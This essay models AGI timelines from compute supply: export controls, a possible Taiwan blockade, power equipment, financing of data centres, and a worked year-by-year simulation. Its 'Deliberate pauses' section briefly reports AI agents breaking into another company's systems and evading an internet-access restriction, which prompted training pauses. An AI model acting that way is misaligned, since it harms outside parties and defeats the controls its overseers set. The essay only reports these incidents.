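Horinger's operating buildings have 170 megawatts of IT power, about 14 per cent of Colossus 2's, and provide roughly half as much compute per megawatt as Colossus 2. China's plentiful electricity can't make up for a shortage of chips.

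The 7 per cent figure compares two sites rather than two countries, and Horinger may not be China's largest. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) puts another site at 123,000 H100-equivalents and projects 388,000 for the third quarter of 2027. According to Epoch AI, an American site had reached 300,000 by June 2025, so the largest Chinese sites seem to be about two years behind.

### How much do export controls move an AGI date?

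Export controls hardly change the number of chips in the world while Nvidia can sell everything it makes. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the remote-access rule would cost Nvidia $44 billion to $62 billion of data centre revenue next year. Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, replied that the company would lose nothing because it had a backlog of other orders (The Vanguard USA, *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China*, 2026). Kress has an interest in reassuring investors, but her claim fits the evidence of shortages in memory and packaging.

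A tenth of the world's AI compute goes to China. If it went to other countries instead, they would have 11 per cent more, which is about six weeks' growth at 2.5-fold a year. A Chinese developer that lost half its chips, however, would be set back nine months. Export controls therefore make very little difference to a forecast of when AGI will first be built, though they matter a great deal to a forecast of when China will have it.

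A single decision can still make a large difference to China's compute supply. If Beijing admitted the 600,000 chips in Hong Kong, China would gain as much compute as Huawei produces in eight months. The Council on Foreign Relations calculates that three million H200s would give China more AI computing power than it could produce at home until 2028 or 2029.

These decisions are also frequent. In January 2025 the Biden administration published a worldwide system of chip licences. The Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce it, approved exports of the H200 in December, and restricted remote access in November 2026. That makes four major changes in 23 months. At that rate, a model that keeps China's share constant for five years leaves out about ten changes. A more realistic model would have loose, moderate and strict sets of rules, each with its own level of Chinese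 imports, and would switch between them about twice a year.

### If Taiwan's factories stopped

Most of TSMC's factories are in Taiwan. The company makes 90 per cent of the world's advanced processor wafers, so even if a tenth of those came from its factories elsewhere, Taiwan would still make about 81 per cent of the total. TSMC also does most of its advanced packaging in Taiwan, so a processor made at its Arizona plant may still have to be shipped there to be finished.

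A blockade would stop new chips from leaving but wouldn't affect the ones already running abroad. Memory and packaging allow world output of 24 million to 33 million H100-equivalents in 2026, and Epoch AI's estimate for Nvidia suggests that output will be near the top of that range. If output is 33 million, designers will have sold about 53 million in total by the end of the year.

Suppose a blockade began on 1 January 2027, lasted a year, and cut world chip output to a fifth of its 2026 level. The total stock of chips would rise to only about 60 million by the end of 2027, compared with about 135 million if sales had grown 2.5-fold. If the factories then resumed where they had left off, the world would be about a year behind. The delay is roughly as long as the interruption because the stock barely grows in the meantime.

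The leading developers might lose less than a year, because they use well under half of the world's running chips and could outbid other users for some of the rest. Widespread use of AGI would be set back more.

If fighting destroyed the factories, the interruption would last until other countries had replaced them. That could take longer than the usual two years per factory. TSMC needed more than three years to bring its first Arizona plant into volume production, even with its Taiwanese engineers and suppliers available. Replacing most of Taiwan's output would also require many EUV machines from ASML at once. Samsung and Intel have some advanced capacity, but chip designers would have to adapt their designs to it. Four to six years seems a reasonable guess for recovering most of the lost output, though nobody has had to replace an industry like this.

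### Transformers, batteries and tariffs

Sims (2026), in *Nearly half of US data centers planned for 2026 are facing delays*, reports that American data centre builders also depend on China for ordinary electrical equipment such as transformers and batteries, despite steep tariffs, because American factories can't make enough. Analysts at Sightline Climate expected 30 to 50 per cent of the American AI data centres planned for 2026 to be delayed or cancelled, mainly because developers had trouble getting electrical equipment and power. They didn't separate the two causes, so the figure is an upper limit on the effect of equipment shortages.

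A model needs to treat tariffs and export bans differently. If Chinese parts make up 3 per cent of a site's cost, a 50 per cent tariff adds 1.5 per cent to the total cost, and a developer who expects billions of dollars in revenue will pay it. A ban, however, leaves the site without a part it needs to run. Large transformers already take three to four years to arrive, so other suppliers can't quickly fill the gap.

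The capacity that a ban would delay is:

late capacity = planned capacity × share of sites needing Chinese parts × share of those parts that builders can't replace

For example, if 30 per cent of the 21 gigawatts that SemiAnalysis expected in 2026 needed Chinese parts, and builders could replace half of them in time, about 3 gigawatts would be late. Both percentages are placeholders, and a modeller would need better ones from builders or customs records.

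The risk of a ban varies over time. The current trade truce between the United States and China runs until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. China's commerce ministry has also threatened unspecified countermeasures against the remote-access rule, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). A dispute about chips could therefore delay deliveries of transformers.

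### Deliberate pauses

AI developers can also choose to slow down. In August 2026 OpenAI disclosed that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, after its agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. In September it stopped more training when an agent evaded a restriction on internet access. Anthropic also suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks. That month its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to coordinate the pace of development, and Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed.

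Governments haven't agreed to an international pause. In September the United States and China arranged a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", due to meet by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). In November Trump and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. That agreement doesn't limit training or chip production. At a summit the day before the Straits Times report, Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" the technology, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). A pause therefore looks unlikely in the near future, though a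 serious accident could change that.

During a training pause, unlike a blockade, chips keep arriving. Suppose every developer stopped research for six months, two years before AGI would otherwise have arrived, while the stock of chips kept growing 2.6-fold a year. If progress depended only on the total compute used for research so far, the pause would delay AGI by little more than a month, because most of that total would come from the last year or so before AGI. If each research step had to wait for the results of the one before, the delay could be the full six months. A model should use a range between these two delays, and lengthen the delay if the pause also led companies to cancel chip orders.

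### Putting a rare event into the model

The usual way to include such an event is to give it a yearly probability, a size and a duration. If a blockade has a 3 per cent chance of starting in any year, the chance of at least one in five years is:

1 − 0.97⁵ = 0.141, or about 14 per cent

Suppose AGI would arrive at the end of 2031 without a blockade, and a blockade before then would delay it by three years. If the chance of a blockade is 14 per cent, AGI arrives at the end of 2031 in 86 per cent of cases and at the end of 2034 in the rest. A forecaster who lowered the growth rate to allow for the average delay would get a date about five months after the end of 2031, which is the right average but not when AGI arrives in either case.

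A full model draws a random number for each year to decide whether an event starts. If one does, the model draws its size and duration from a range, reduces the affected input for that long, and calculates the rest as usual. Several thousand runs show how often AGI arrives by each date.

The table gives illustrative values for each channel. Only the rate of rule changes comes from a count of past events.

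| Event | Chance per year | Chance in five years | Effect in the model | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blockade of Taiwan | 3% | 14% | New chips fall by about 80% | 1–6 years |
| China stops exporting electrical parts | 10% | 41% | 10–20% of new American sites open late | 3–18 months |
| A government orders a pause in training | 5% | 23% | Research stops, but chips keep arriving | 3–12 months |
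| Washington or Beijing changes the chip trade rules | 88% | Almost 100% | China's share changes, world output hardly does | About 6 months, until the next change |

With these values, the chance that at least one of the first three events happens within five years is 61 per cent if they are independent. They probably aren't. A war over Taiwan would almost certainly stop trade in transformers as well, so the model should first sample whether a war happens and then apply its effects to every input it would disrupt.

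The probabilities are very weakly supported. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders give a 30 per cent chance that war derails AGI by 2043, or about 1.8 per cent a year, and their figure for regulation is the same. Both figures are the judgements of two people, and they leave out milder events.

History doesn't narrow the range much. China hasn't blockaded the main island of Taiwan in the 77 years since 1949. Even if the chance had been 3 per cent every year, there would have been about a 10 per cent chance of no blockade in that time, so the record doesn't rule out 3 per cent. It is also consistent with 0.3 per cent. China's navy is much stronger now than it was for most of that period, so the older years are a poor guide.

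It may also be wrong to assume that the chance of a pause is the same every year. OpenAI paused its training because its agents had become capable enough to do real damage, and governments may become more willing to intervene as AI becomes more powerful. In that case, the chance of a pause should rise in the last few years before AGI, when a delay matters most to the forecast.

### Why a forecast needs two dates

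Because the probabilities are so uncertain, a forecaster should publish the date without a major disruption, the date with one, and the chance of the disruption. In the example, these are the end of 2031, the end of 2034 and 14 per cent. Someone who thinks a blockade has only a 1 per cent chance each year can replace the 14 per cent with 5 per cent and keep the rest of the forecast. If the forecaster published only a single date, readers couldn't tell how much of it came from the chip model and how much from an opinion about war.

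Separate dates also make the forecast easier to grade. If a blockade starts in 2028 and AGI arrives in 2034, a forecaster who published only 2031 will look wrong, even if the chip model was excellent. If there is no blockade, readers can check the first date, but one outcome can't show whether the 14 per cent was reasonable.

Many published forecasts don't make clear whether their dates allow for disruptions such as war. METR's median of late 2032 for automating nearly all AI research assumes steady growth, and so no disruption. A Metaculus forecaster is supposed to allow for everything, including war. If both give 2032, the Metaculus forecaster may expect faster progress than METR does in a world without disruption.

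## How long will investors keep paying?

Companies will build the chip plants, power plants and data centres in a hardware forecast only if someone keeps paying for them. The largest technology companies used to pay mostly out of their own cash flow, but in 2026 their building costs outgrew it.

### What a gigawatt costs

An AI data centre costs about $44 billion to build per gigawatt of server power, or about $30 billion per gigawatt of facility power, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025). Computing hardware accounts for $30 billion of the $44 billion, and the building, cooling, electrical equipment, labour and land make up the rest.

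Other estimates of the cost per gigawatt are similar. *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025) reports estimates of $35 billion from the broker Bernstein and $50 billion to $60 billion from Nvidia. Bernstein thinks Nvidia's figure is based on later, more expensive chips. Foxconn estimates $47 billion with Nvidia's Rubin chips, according to Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Data Centers Could Cost $47 Billion Per Gigawatt*.

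In a newer model from Epoch AI, a data centre costs about $8.5 billion a year per gigawatt of IT power, including electricity, staff and a return to investors. The cost rises to $13 billion if the hardware lasts only three years and falls to $7 billion if it lasts seven. Pandey and colleagues estimated that a gigawatt can earn $10 billion to $12 billion a year. With those earnings, a data centre makes money in Epoch AI's main case but loses money if the owner has to replace the chips after three years.

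Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent company), Meta and Microsoft together invested $224 billion in 2024 and $413 billion in 2025, according to Quartz. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts their planned investment for 2026 at $720 billion to $740 billion. At $30 billion per gigawatt of facility power, the midpoint of $730 billion would buy about 24 gigawatts. The actual capacity is lower, because some of the money goes to warehouses and ordinary servers.

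### Capital spending has passed cash flow

Operating cash flow is the money a company's business brings in before it invests. In June 2026, Epoch AI calculated that the combined operating cash flow of Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle was growing 23 per cent a year and their capital spending was growing 70 per cent. On those trends, spending would overtake cash flow around the third quarter.

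The five companies invested $556.9 billion in the first nine months of the year, more than their cash flow of $542.9 billion, according to *Big Tech returns smallest share of cash to shareholders in 15 years* (Murugaboopathy, 2026). Spending had never exceeded cash flow in data going back to 2011. Advisor Perspectives (2026) finds that it first did so in the second quarter, which is within the range Epoch AI got by fitting the trend to different periods.

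The table gives third-quarter figures in billions of dollars for every company except Oracle, whose spending had already passed its cash flow by June. The figures come from Murugaboopathy, Ehsan's *Big Tech Now Spends More on AI Than It Brings In* (2026) and 王's *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负* (2026).

| Company | Operating cash flow | Capital spending | Difference | Crossing date on Epoch AI's trends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
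| Amazon | 42.4 | 75.9 | −33.5 | Mid-2026 |
| Alphabet | 42.3 | 51.4 | −9.1 | Early 2027 |
| Meta | 32.8 | 34.9 | −2.1 | Third quarter of 2027 |
| Microsoft | 58.0 | 39.4 | +18.6 | Third quarter of 2028 |

Epoch AI's trends predicted the total well but single companies less well. Alphabet crossed at least three quarters earlier than projected, and Meta a year earlier. Alphabet paid a $5.2 billion European fine that quarter, but it would have been about $4 billion short even without the fine.

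All five companies are still profitable, because accountants spread the cost of a data centre over its useful life. But they need outside funding to keep expanding. They have already cut share buybacks from $81.8 billion in the first nine months of 2025 to $13.6 billion in the same months of 2026, which freed $68 billion but left few buybacks to cut. Amazon raised $48.1 billion of long-term debt in the third quarter.

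Shareholders are getting nervous. Phillips (2026) reports in *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club* that Meta's shares fell 7 per cent after its results, although the company had over $82 billion in cash and securities. Alphabet's shares fell 12.6 per cent.

In *Who pays for the AI revolution?*, Brill (2026) expects the largest companies' shortfall to reach about $200 billion in 2027 and disappear by 2029. He manages bond funds at Invesco, which may hold these companies' debt, so he isn't neutral. According to 王, the rating agency S&P also expects cash flow to recover only by 2029.

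Brill's figure for 2027 implies a break in the trend. CryptoPotato's *Big Tech Spent $230B on AI* cites third-quarter totals of $230 billion in spending and $199 billion in cash flow across all five companies. If both totals are the same in the fourth quarter and then grow at Epoch AI's rates, spending will exceed cash flow by more than $400 billion in 2027. Anyone who continues the spending trend in a hardware forecast therefore needs to assume that lenders will provide twice what Brill expects.

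### Who can still borrow

Anthropic's building programme is a good test of what lenders will accept. The company announced it in November 2025, at a planned cost of $50 billion, when its revenue was running at less than $9 billion a year. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traced nearly $50 billion of the programme's funding to debt.

A company created to buy more than a gigawatt of Google's chips and lease them to Anthropic for five years borrowed $34.5 billion. If Anthropic stops paying, the chip designer Broadcom will cover most losses on $30 billion of that debt. Developers borrowed another $15.2 billion to build data centres with 1.43 gigawatts of IT power, and Google guarantees part of the rent. Together, the loans come to about $45 billion per gigawatt, close to Epoch AI's estimate of the construction cost.

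Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on the growth of leading developers' compute. Lenders provided $4.5 billion of the chip financing without Broadcom's guarantee, but charged 8.5 per cent interest, compared with 5.75 per cent on the largest guaranteed part. By August, debt for Anthropic's chip leases had reached $71 billion, according to Forkast.

The guarantees may be harder to extend. Broadcom and its partners hope to finance more than 20 gigawatts in this way by 2028. On the same terms, Broadcom would have to guarantee about $600 billion, and each new guarantee makes the earlier ones less dependable.

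Lenders have also become choosier since Epoch AI published its analysis. CNA's *AI debt selloff exposes growing divide in financing its growth* compares how much more interest investors want on AI companies' bonds than on safe ones. In the three months to early December, that premium rose by a median of 0.15 percentage points for Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, 1.18 points for data centre projects and 1.78 points for Oracle. It rose 5.57 points for CoreWeave, whose unsecured bonds now yield about 17.5 per cent. Borrowing the $44 billion for a gigawatt at that rate would cost $7.7 billion a year in interest, most of what the gigawatt earns. CoreWeave expects to pay only 7 to 7.5 per cent on its next loan, which it will secure with Nvidia chips.

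Other small builders are struggling too. Anthropic may be able to cancel a $45 billion contract with the British company Nscale if Nscale can't fund its data centre or misses the delivery date, according to 정 (2026), in *美 AI 데이터센터 건설 차질 늘어⋯전력난·자금 부담 탓*. The Information calls capital the main bottleneck in AI construction in its introduction to a panel of executives from CoreWeave and two similar companies, and for companies like theirs it probably is. But as long as memory limits chip production, stronger buyers will take the chips that weak ones can't afford, so total world compute will be lower only if the giants cut back as well.

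Construction delays make the shortage of money worse. Elon Musk warned in November that a gap of a few months between paying for compute and earning from it would require hundreds of billions of dollars in extra funding across the industry, according to Mint's *Musk warns delay in data center buildout could leave AI companies short*. He published no calculation, as IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Warns Data Centre Delays Could Leave AI Firms Short* (2026) points out, and his own company competes for the same money. But his estimate is consistent with a rough calculation, since a three-month delay ties up about $250 billion when spending is nearly $1 trillion a year.

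### Would investors rather wait and see?

In 2025 Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho of Epoch AI predicted that compute growth would soon slow because investors would increase their spending in steps. Nobody knows what a system built with a thousand times more compute would earn, so an investor would rather pay for ten times more, see what the resulting products bring in, and then decide again. Larger projects also take longer to complete, so investors wait longer for each result. The planner in *GATE* faces no such uncertainty about earnings.

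| What the developer needs | Investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Its own chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
| A new data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| A very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| A major upgrade to a chip plant | $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new advanced chip plant | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

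Going from $30 million to $300 billion takes four tenfold increases and adds four to five years of lead time, so Edelman and Ho estimate that each tenfold increase adds about a year.

Edelman and Ho estimated that OpenAI had just over $15 billion of compute in mid-2025, growing 2.2-fold a year. A trillion dollars is 67 times as much, or 1.8 tenfold increases. At 2.2-fold a year, OpenAI would have a trillion-dollar cluster in 5.3 years, around 2030. A one-year delay for each tenfold increase should move the date to about 2032, but they give about 2035.

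They explain only that the delays "accumulate". Their date makes sense if the longer wait applies to every yearly expansion. Suppose each 2.2-fold increase takes a year plus the extra lead time for its size. The extra time rises from zero at $15 billion to 1.8 years at $1 trillion, so it averages about 0.9 years:

total delay ≈ 5.3 expansions × 0.9 years ≈ 5 years

This only works if investors won't start one expansion until the previous one is running. If they order the next data centre while the last is still under construction, the longer lead time delays the trillion-dollar cluster only once, by 1.8 years. Companies currently order ahead. At the end of September 2026, Alphabet had $924 billion of future purchase commitments, according to Fitzgerald, more than four times its planned capital spending for the year.

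Edelman and Ho list several reasons their forecast could be wrong. Better benchmarks might let investors judge a system's value before its release. Developers can apply for permits before they have funding, governments could pay to speed up construction, and robots might eventually do some of the building. The forecast also covers all of a developer's compute, and Edelman and Ho thought training runs could still grow fivefold a year for another year or two if developers gave them a larger share of the chips.

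Edelman and Ho also say that a tenfold increase might add only four months to lead times "instead of 8 months", although their main calculation uses a year. If investors wait at every step, the delay is 3.2 years at eight months per tenfold increase and 1.6 years at four months.

Spending hasn't slowed so far. The four largest companies invested 84 per cent more in 2025 than in 2024, and their plans for 2026 imply growth of about 77 per cent. Analysts' consensus forecast for AI capital spending in 2026 rose from about $485 billion in January to $730 billion by July, according to The Next Web (2026).

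OpenAI's starting point also looks too low now. If the 1.9 gigawatts it had at the end of 2025 were IT power, that capacity would cost over $70 billion at Epoch AI's prices, though OpenAI's older chips may have been cheaper. Starting from $70 billion, even an investor who waits at every step would reach a trillion dollars in about 2031.

Spending in 2027 should be a better test. Fitzgerald expects the four companies to invest about $1 trillion, which would be growth of only 37 per cent. 王 reports that the industry expects $1.3 trillion, which would continue the current pace.

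### How revenue feeds back into investment

More capable AI brings in more revenue, which persuades investors to pay for more compute, which developers use to make AI more capable. A forecaster can put a number on the middle link. Epoch AI's $44 billion works out at about $39 billion per gigawatt of IT power, and the yearly cost of $8.5 billion is 22 per cent of that. An investor who wants to cover the full cost can therefore afford:

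investment = expected increase in yearly revenue ÷ 0.22

By this rule, the $413 billion that the four companies invested in 2025 needs about $90 billion of extra revenue a year, and the $730 billion planned for 2026 needs about $160 billion. Third-quarter cloud revenue at Amazon, Microsoft and Google was about $39 billion higher than a year earlier, or $157 billion at an annual rate. That increase easily covers the 2025 investment and nearly covers the 2026 investment, though much of what the 2026 money buys isn't running yet.

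The comparison favors the companies, because cloud revenue includes work unrelated to AI and rent from AI developers that are spending investors' money. It also leaves out Meta, which earns its return mainly through better advertising.

Under the rule, investment depends on how much investors expect revenue to grow, so investment can collapse while revenue is still rising. If AI revenue is $200 billion and investors expect it to double, they can afford to invest about $900 billion. If they expect it to grow by half, they can afford only about $450 billion.

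Expectations are easy to get wrong because buyers must commit to compute a year or two ahead. Rao, Anthropic's finance chief, warns in 24/7 Wall St. (2026) that small changes in monthly growth compound into very different outcomes. For example, a company that plans for 10 per cent monthly growth but gets 8 per cent will have 36 per cent less revenue than planned after two years, and may have signed leases it can't pay for.

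Existing contracts delay the effect of a disappointment:

spending = committed share × planned spending + (1 − committed share) × affordable investment

If two-thirds of next year's spending is already under contract and the affordable amount falls to half of the plan, spending drops by only a sixth in the first year. Data centres under construction then keep opening for another year or two. Recovery is also slow. Edelman and Ho estimate that a chipmaker that cancels work during the slump would later need about two years for a major plant upgrade and four to five for a new advanced plant.

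Nobody has a good equation for how capability turns into revenue. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $47 billion in May 2026, according to Epoch AI, and a modeller who had fitted revenue to benchmark scores would probably not have predicted that rise. Modellers should therefore run the model with a wide range of revenue growth rates, including low ones for the case where AI keeps improving but customers are slow to pay for it. Disappointing revenue in 2027 would affect a forecast of AGI in 2035 much more than a forecast of AGI in 2028.

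## How can the parts be joined in one model?

A data centre needs chips, power and money at the same time, so separate forecasts of the three don't show how much compute there will be. The simplest way to combine them is to work out how much compute each input allows and take the lowest result. In August 2024, Epoch AI used this method to estimate the largest training run a developer could carry out in 2030.

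### The lowest of four ceilings

| Input | Estimate for one training run in 2030 | Largest run it allows, in FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Power | 2–45 gigawatts, spread over several American sites | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | 20–400 million H100-equivalents, with a median of 100 million | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰, with a median of 9 × 10²⁹ |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
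| Latency | The shortest time in which a model can process its training data | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

Each range has an 80 per cent chance of containing the true value. For power, Epoch AI started from its estimate of 30 gigawatts for all American AI data centres. It assumed that the company with the largest share would have a third of this and use 80 per cent of its share for one training run, or about 8 gigawatts.

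The 80 per cent figure assumes that serving last year's models takes as much compute as training them did, and that training compute grows fourfold a year. This year's training then uses four times as much compute as serving, or 80 per cent of the total. If training compute only doubled each year, its share would fall to two-thirds.

The data ceiling relies on a rule of thumb that a model should train on 20 tokens for each of its parameters, the numbers it learns. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so:

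FLOP = 6 × (tokens ÷ 20) × tokens = 0.3 × tokens²

The 500 trillion tokens of text on the indexed web would therefore support a run of 7.5 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Images and video add to this, but nobody knows how useful they are compared with text. Because the formula squares the number of tokens, the uncertainty about data is far larger in FLOP.

Latency limits the size of a training run because each batch of data has to pass through the model's layers in order, and one batch has to finish before the next starts. Larger models have more layers and need more data, so beyond some size a run can't finish within nine months however many chips it uses.

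Epoch AI concluded that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030, with power as the tightest limit and chips the next tightest. That is about 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's training run and would continue the fourfold annual growth in training compute at the time of the analysis.

The power estimate is now out of date. If American AI data centres reach 100 gigawatts by 2030, as Ostrovsky extrapolates, one training run would get 26 gigawatts under the same assumptions about shares. At the 2024 conversion rate of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP for 6 gigawatts, that is enough for about 9 × 10²⁹ FLOP, the same as the median estimate for chips. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that chip production is unlikely to stop the largest training runs from growing at current rates before 2030, provided that investment continues.

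A developer may choose to do far less than these ceilings allow. They allow one run to occupy about 26 per cent of all AI chips. If OpenAI's final training runs still took a tenth of its research compute at the end of 2025, they used about half of 1 per cent of the world's running chips.

Epoch AI's model can also produce ceilings for other years, but only from smooth growth rates. It doesn't account for data centres opening two years late, chips sitting unused until a building is ready, or wars. It also leaves out investment decisions, so better AI can't attract more funding and funding can't run out. The model estimates the size of a training run, and turning that into an AGI date takes several more steps.

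Taking the lowest figure to find the limit works only with quantities, not growth rates. A teaching tool from Stanford takes the lowest growth rate, and with its default values the limit is energy, at 15 per cent a year. But a slow-growing input isn't a limit if there is plenty of it. Suppose there is power for twice as many chips as the factories have made. If power grows 15 per cent a year and chips grow 45 per cent, chips will remain the limit for three years. According to its page, the tool is a toy and its inputs aren't really independent.

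### A model that runs year by year

A fuller model runs period by period and tracks what is left over from each. The version below uses years, though quarters would be better for delays of a few months. It measures chips, power and money by the gigawatts of server power that each can support.

1. **Projects.** List the known data centres with their planned capacities and opening dates. For each one, draw at random whether the developer finishes it and how late it opens, using the odds for its stage of approval. Few companies announce projects more than about three years ahead, so later years also need an assumed growth rate for new projects.

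   power available = new sites with power + unused space from last year + space freed by retired chips

2. **Chips.** Calculate how many chips the supplies of wafers, packaging and memory each allow, and take the lowest. Multiply by the power each chip needs, including its share of the server.

   chips available = this year's deliveries + chips left over from last year

3. **Money.** Divide the year's budget by the cost of a gigawatt.

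   affordable capacity = budget ÷ cost per gigawatt

4. **Installation.** Builders can install only as much as the scarcest input allows. The model carries unused chips and unused space into the next year.

   installed = lowest of (chips available, power available, affordable capacity)

5. **Retirement.** Remove old chips and add the new ones, converted into H100-equivalents.

   stock = (1 − retirement rate) × last year's stock + installed × H100-equivalents per gigawatt

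6. **The leading developer.** Multiply the stock by the share that this developer uses. The share needs an upper limit.

7. **Uses.** Divide the developer's compute among training, experiments and serving customers, with shares that add up to one.

8. **Algorithmic progress.** Raise the efficiency of algorithms each year, by an amount that depends on experimental compute and research labour.

9. **Capability.** Calculate the largest training run, check it against the data and latency ceilings, and adjust it for better algorithms.

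   effective compute = FLOP of the largest run × algorithmic efficiency

10. **Threshold.** At the start of each simulation, draw the effective compute that AGI needs from a wide range. AGI arrives in the first year in which the developer has that much.

11. **Feedback.** Use the new level of capability to update expected revenue, next year's budget and the amount of research that AI can do. Then return to step 1.

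The model draws sudden events, such as a blockade, before step 1 of each year.

*GATE* already has something like steps 5 to 11, but its version of step 9 would overestimate the largest training run in a slump, because it adds each year's training compute to a single run that never ends. If training compute grows fourfold a year, all the earlier years together add only a third to the latest year's amount, so the error is small. If it grows 1.3-fold a year, they add more than three times the latest year's amount, making the "largest run" over four times too big.

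Step 8 can change the outcome more than any of the hardware steps. In the theory behind *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, progress eventually stops if compute stops growing. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) instead makes the speed of progress depend on the amount of research compute:

speed of progress = research productivity × (research compute)^½

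With this equation, quadrupling research compute doubles the speed of progress, and a developer that halves its research share to serve more customers still progresses at 71 per cent of its former speed. Progress can continue indefinitely on a fixed number of chips, and even accelerate, because more capable AI raises research productivity. The paper applies the equation only to the period after AI can automate coding. Nobody has good evidence for either this theory or the older one, so it is safer to run both, though a modeller might reasonably use the older theory before that point and this one after it.

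The money loop in step 11 also needs care. Cunningham and colleagues measure the strength of a feedback loop by multiplying the responses along it. For the loop through training compute, this is:

loop strength = capability gained from 1% more compute × revenue gained from 1% more capability × investment gained from 1% more revenue

Each gain is a percentage. They assume that investment rises in proportion to revenue, so the last term is 1. If the product of the terms is above 1, growth can keep accelerating through this loop alone. If it is lower, the loop can't sustain that acceleration by itself, though it can combine with others, such as the one in which AI improves its own algorithms.

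In a year when power is the scarcest input, extra money buys no extra compute, so this loop has no effect until new sites open. A model without physical limits will therefore overestimate how fast revenue can turn into capability.

### Two invented years

The numbers in this example are invented, except for the cost of $44 billion per gigawatt. Buyers pay for hardware when they install it, and money they don't spend goes back to investors.

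| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Chips available | 12 GW | 18 GW new + 2 GW left over = 20 GW |
| Power available | 10 GW | 14 GW |
| Budget | $500 billion, enough for 11.4 GW | $600 billion, enough for 13.6 GW |
| Installed | 10 GW | 13.6 GW |
| Binding constraint | Power | Money |
| Chips left over | 2 GW | 6.4 GW |

In the first year, builders run out of power with $60 billion and 2 gigawatts of chips left over. Two more gigawatts of power would have added only 1.4 gigawatts of computing, because the $60 billion would then have run out. In the second year, there is slightly more power than the budget can use, so more power would add no computing.

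The result depends on who pays for the leftover chips. Computing hardware accounts for about $30 billion of the $44 billion cost per gigawatt, so developers could have spent their spare $60 billion on the 2 gigawatts of leftover chips in the first year. In the second year they would need only $28 billion to house those chips, and the other $572 billion would pay for 13 more gigawatts. The total of 15 gigawatts would exceed the available power, so power would again be the limit and developers would install 14 gigawatts.

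The remaining steps convert gigawatts into compute. Suppose the world starts with 20 million H100-equivalents and retires 10 per cent of them a year. If each new gigawatt powers 1.2 million H100-equivalents in the first year and 1.5 million in the second, the stock grows to 30 million and then to 47 million. A developer whose share rises from 10 to 12 per cent has 3 million at the end of the first year and 5.7 million at the end of the second. If its algorithms also become three times as efficient over that second year, and it divides its compute between uses in the same proportions, its effective compute grows 5.7-fold over the year.

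A forecaster who looked only at chip deliveries would expect 56 million H100-equivalents at the end of the second year, 18 per cent too many. At the rate the stock is growing, that forecast is less than five months early. However, unused chips are accumulating, and the error will keep growing if power and money don't catch up with deliveries.

### One path or thousands

The numbered steps form a system dynamics model, which tracks stocks, the flows into and out of them, delays and feedback. With fixed inputs, the model produces one path. Monte Carlo simulation runs it thousands of times, drawing new values for the uncertain inputs each time, to produce a range of dates with probabilities.

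System dynamics is good at showing how delays cause booms and gluts. Suppose chip factories fall 6 gigawatts a year short of demand, and new ones take two years to build. If manufacturers order 6 gigawatts a year of new capacity now, and the same again next year because the shortage is still there, they will end up with 6 gigawatts a year too much. Turbine makers suffered from a similar mistake in the early 2000s. Random draws around a smooth growth rate would never produce this pattern.

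A system dynamics model can still leave out the most important loops. *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (2026) models the balance between energy supply and demand, but takes the growth of AI's demand as given. It cites work by Turliuk and Sterman on loops that drive this growth, in which people use more AI as it becomes cheaper and more efficient. Its timescale also extends to civilisations that use the energy of whole galaxies, so it isn't much help with the next ten years.

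In *AI for AI*, Crosier, Onghai and Sircar (2026) begin with a model of data centre demand, electricity supply and prices that uses fixed growth rates and gives a single result for each pair of rates. They then make the growth of data centres and power plants random, which gives probabilities for supply, demand and prices. Finally, they add an investor who sets the pace of power plant construction to maximise revenue.

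An AGI forecast needs both methods, with the yearly steps run inside a Monte Carlo simulation. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* already does this for Davidson's model, using 10,000 runs. If the inputs imply a 14 per cent chance of an event, that many runs will nearly always give an estimate between about 13.3 and 14.7 per cent. More runs would make the answer look more precise, but they can't correct a bad guess about the inputs.

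### Why average inputs give the wrong answer

If a forecaster skips the simulation and puts the average value of each input into the model, the result will be too high whenever the scarcest input sets the limit.

Suppose chips and power are each enough for either 8 or 12 gigawatts, with equal chances, and are independent of each other. Each averages 10. There are four equally likely combinations:

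| Chips | Power | Installed |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 8 | 12 | 8 |
| 12 | 8 | 8 |
| 12 | 12 | 12 |

The average installation is 9 gigawatts, because a good outcome for one input can't make up for a bad outcome for the other. With a third input of the same kind, the average falls to 8.5.

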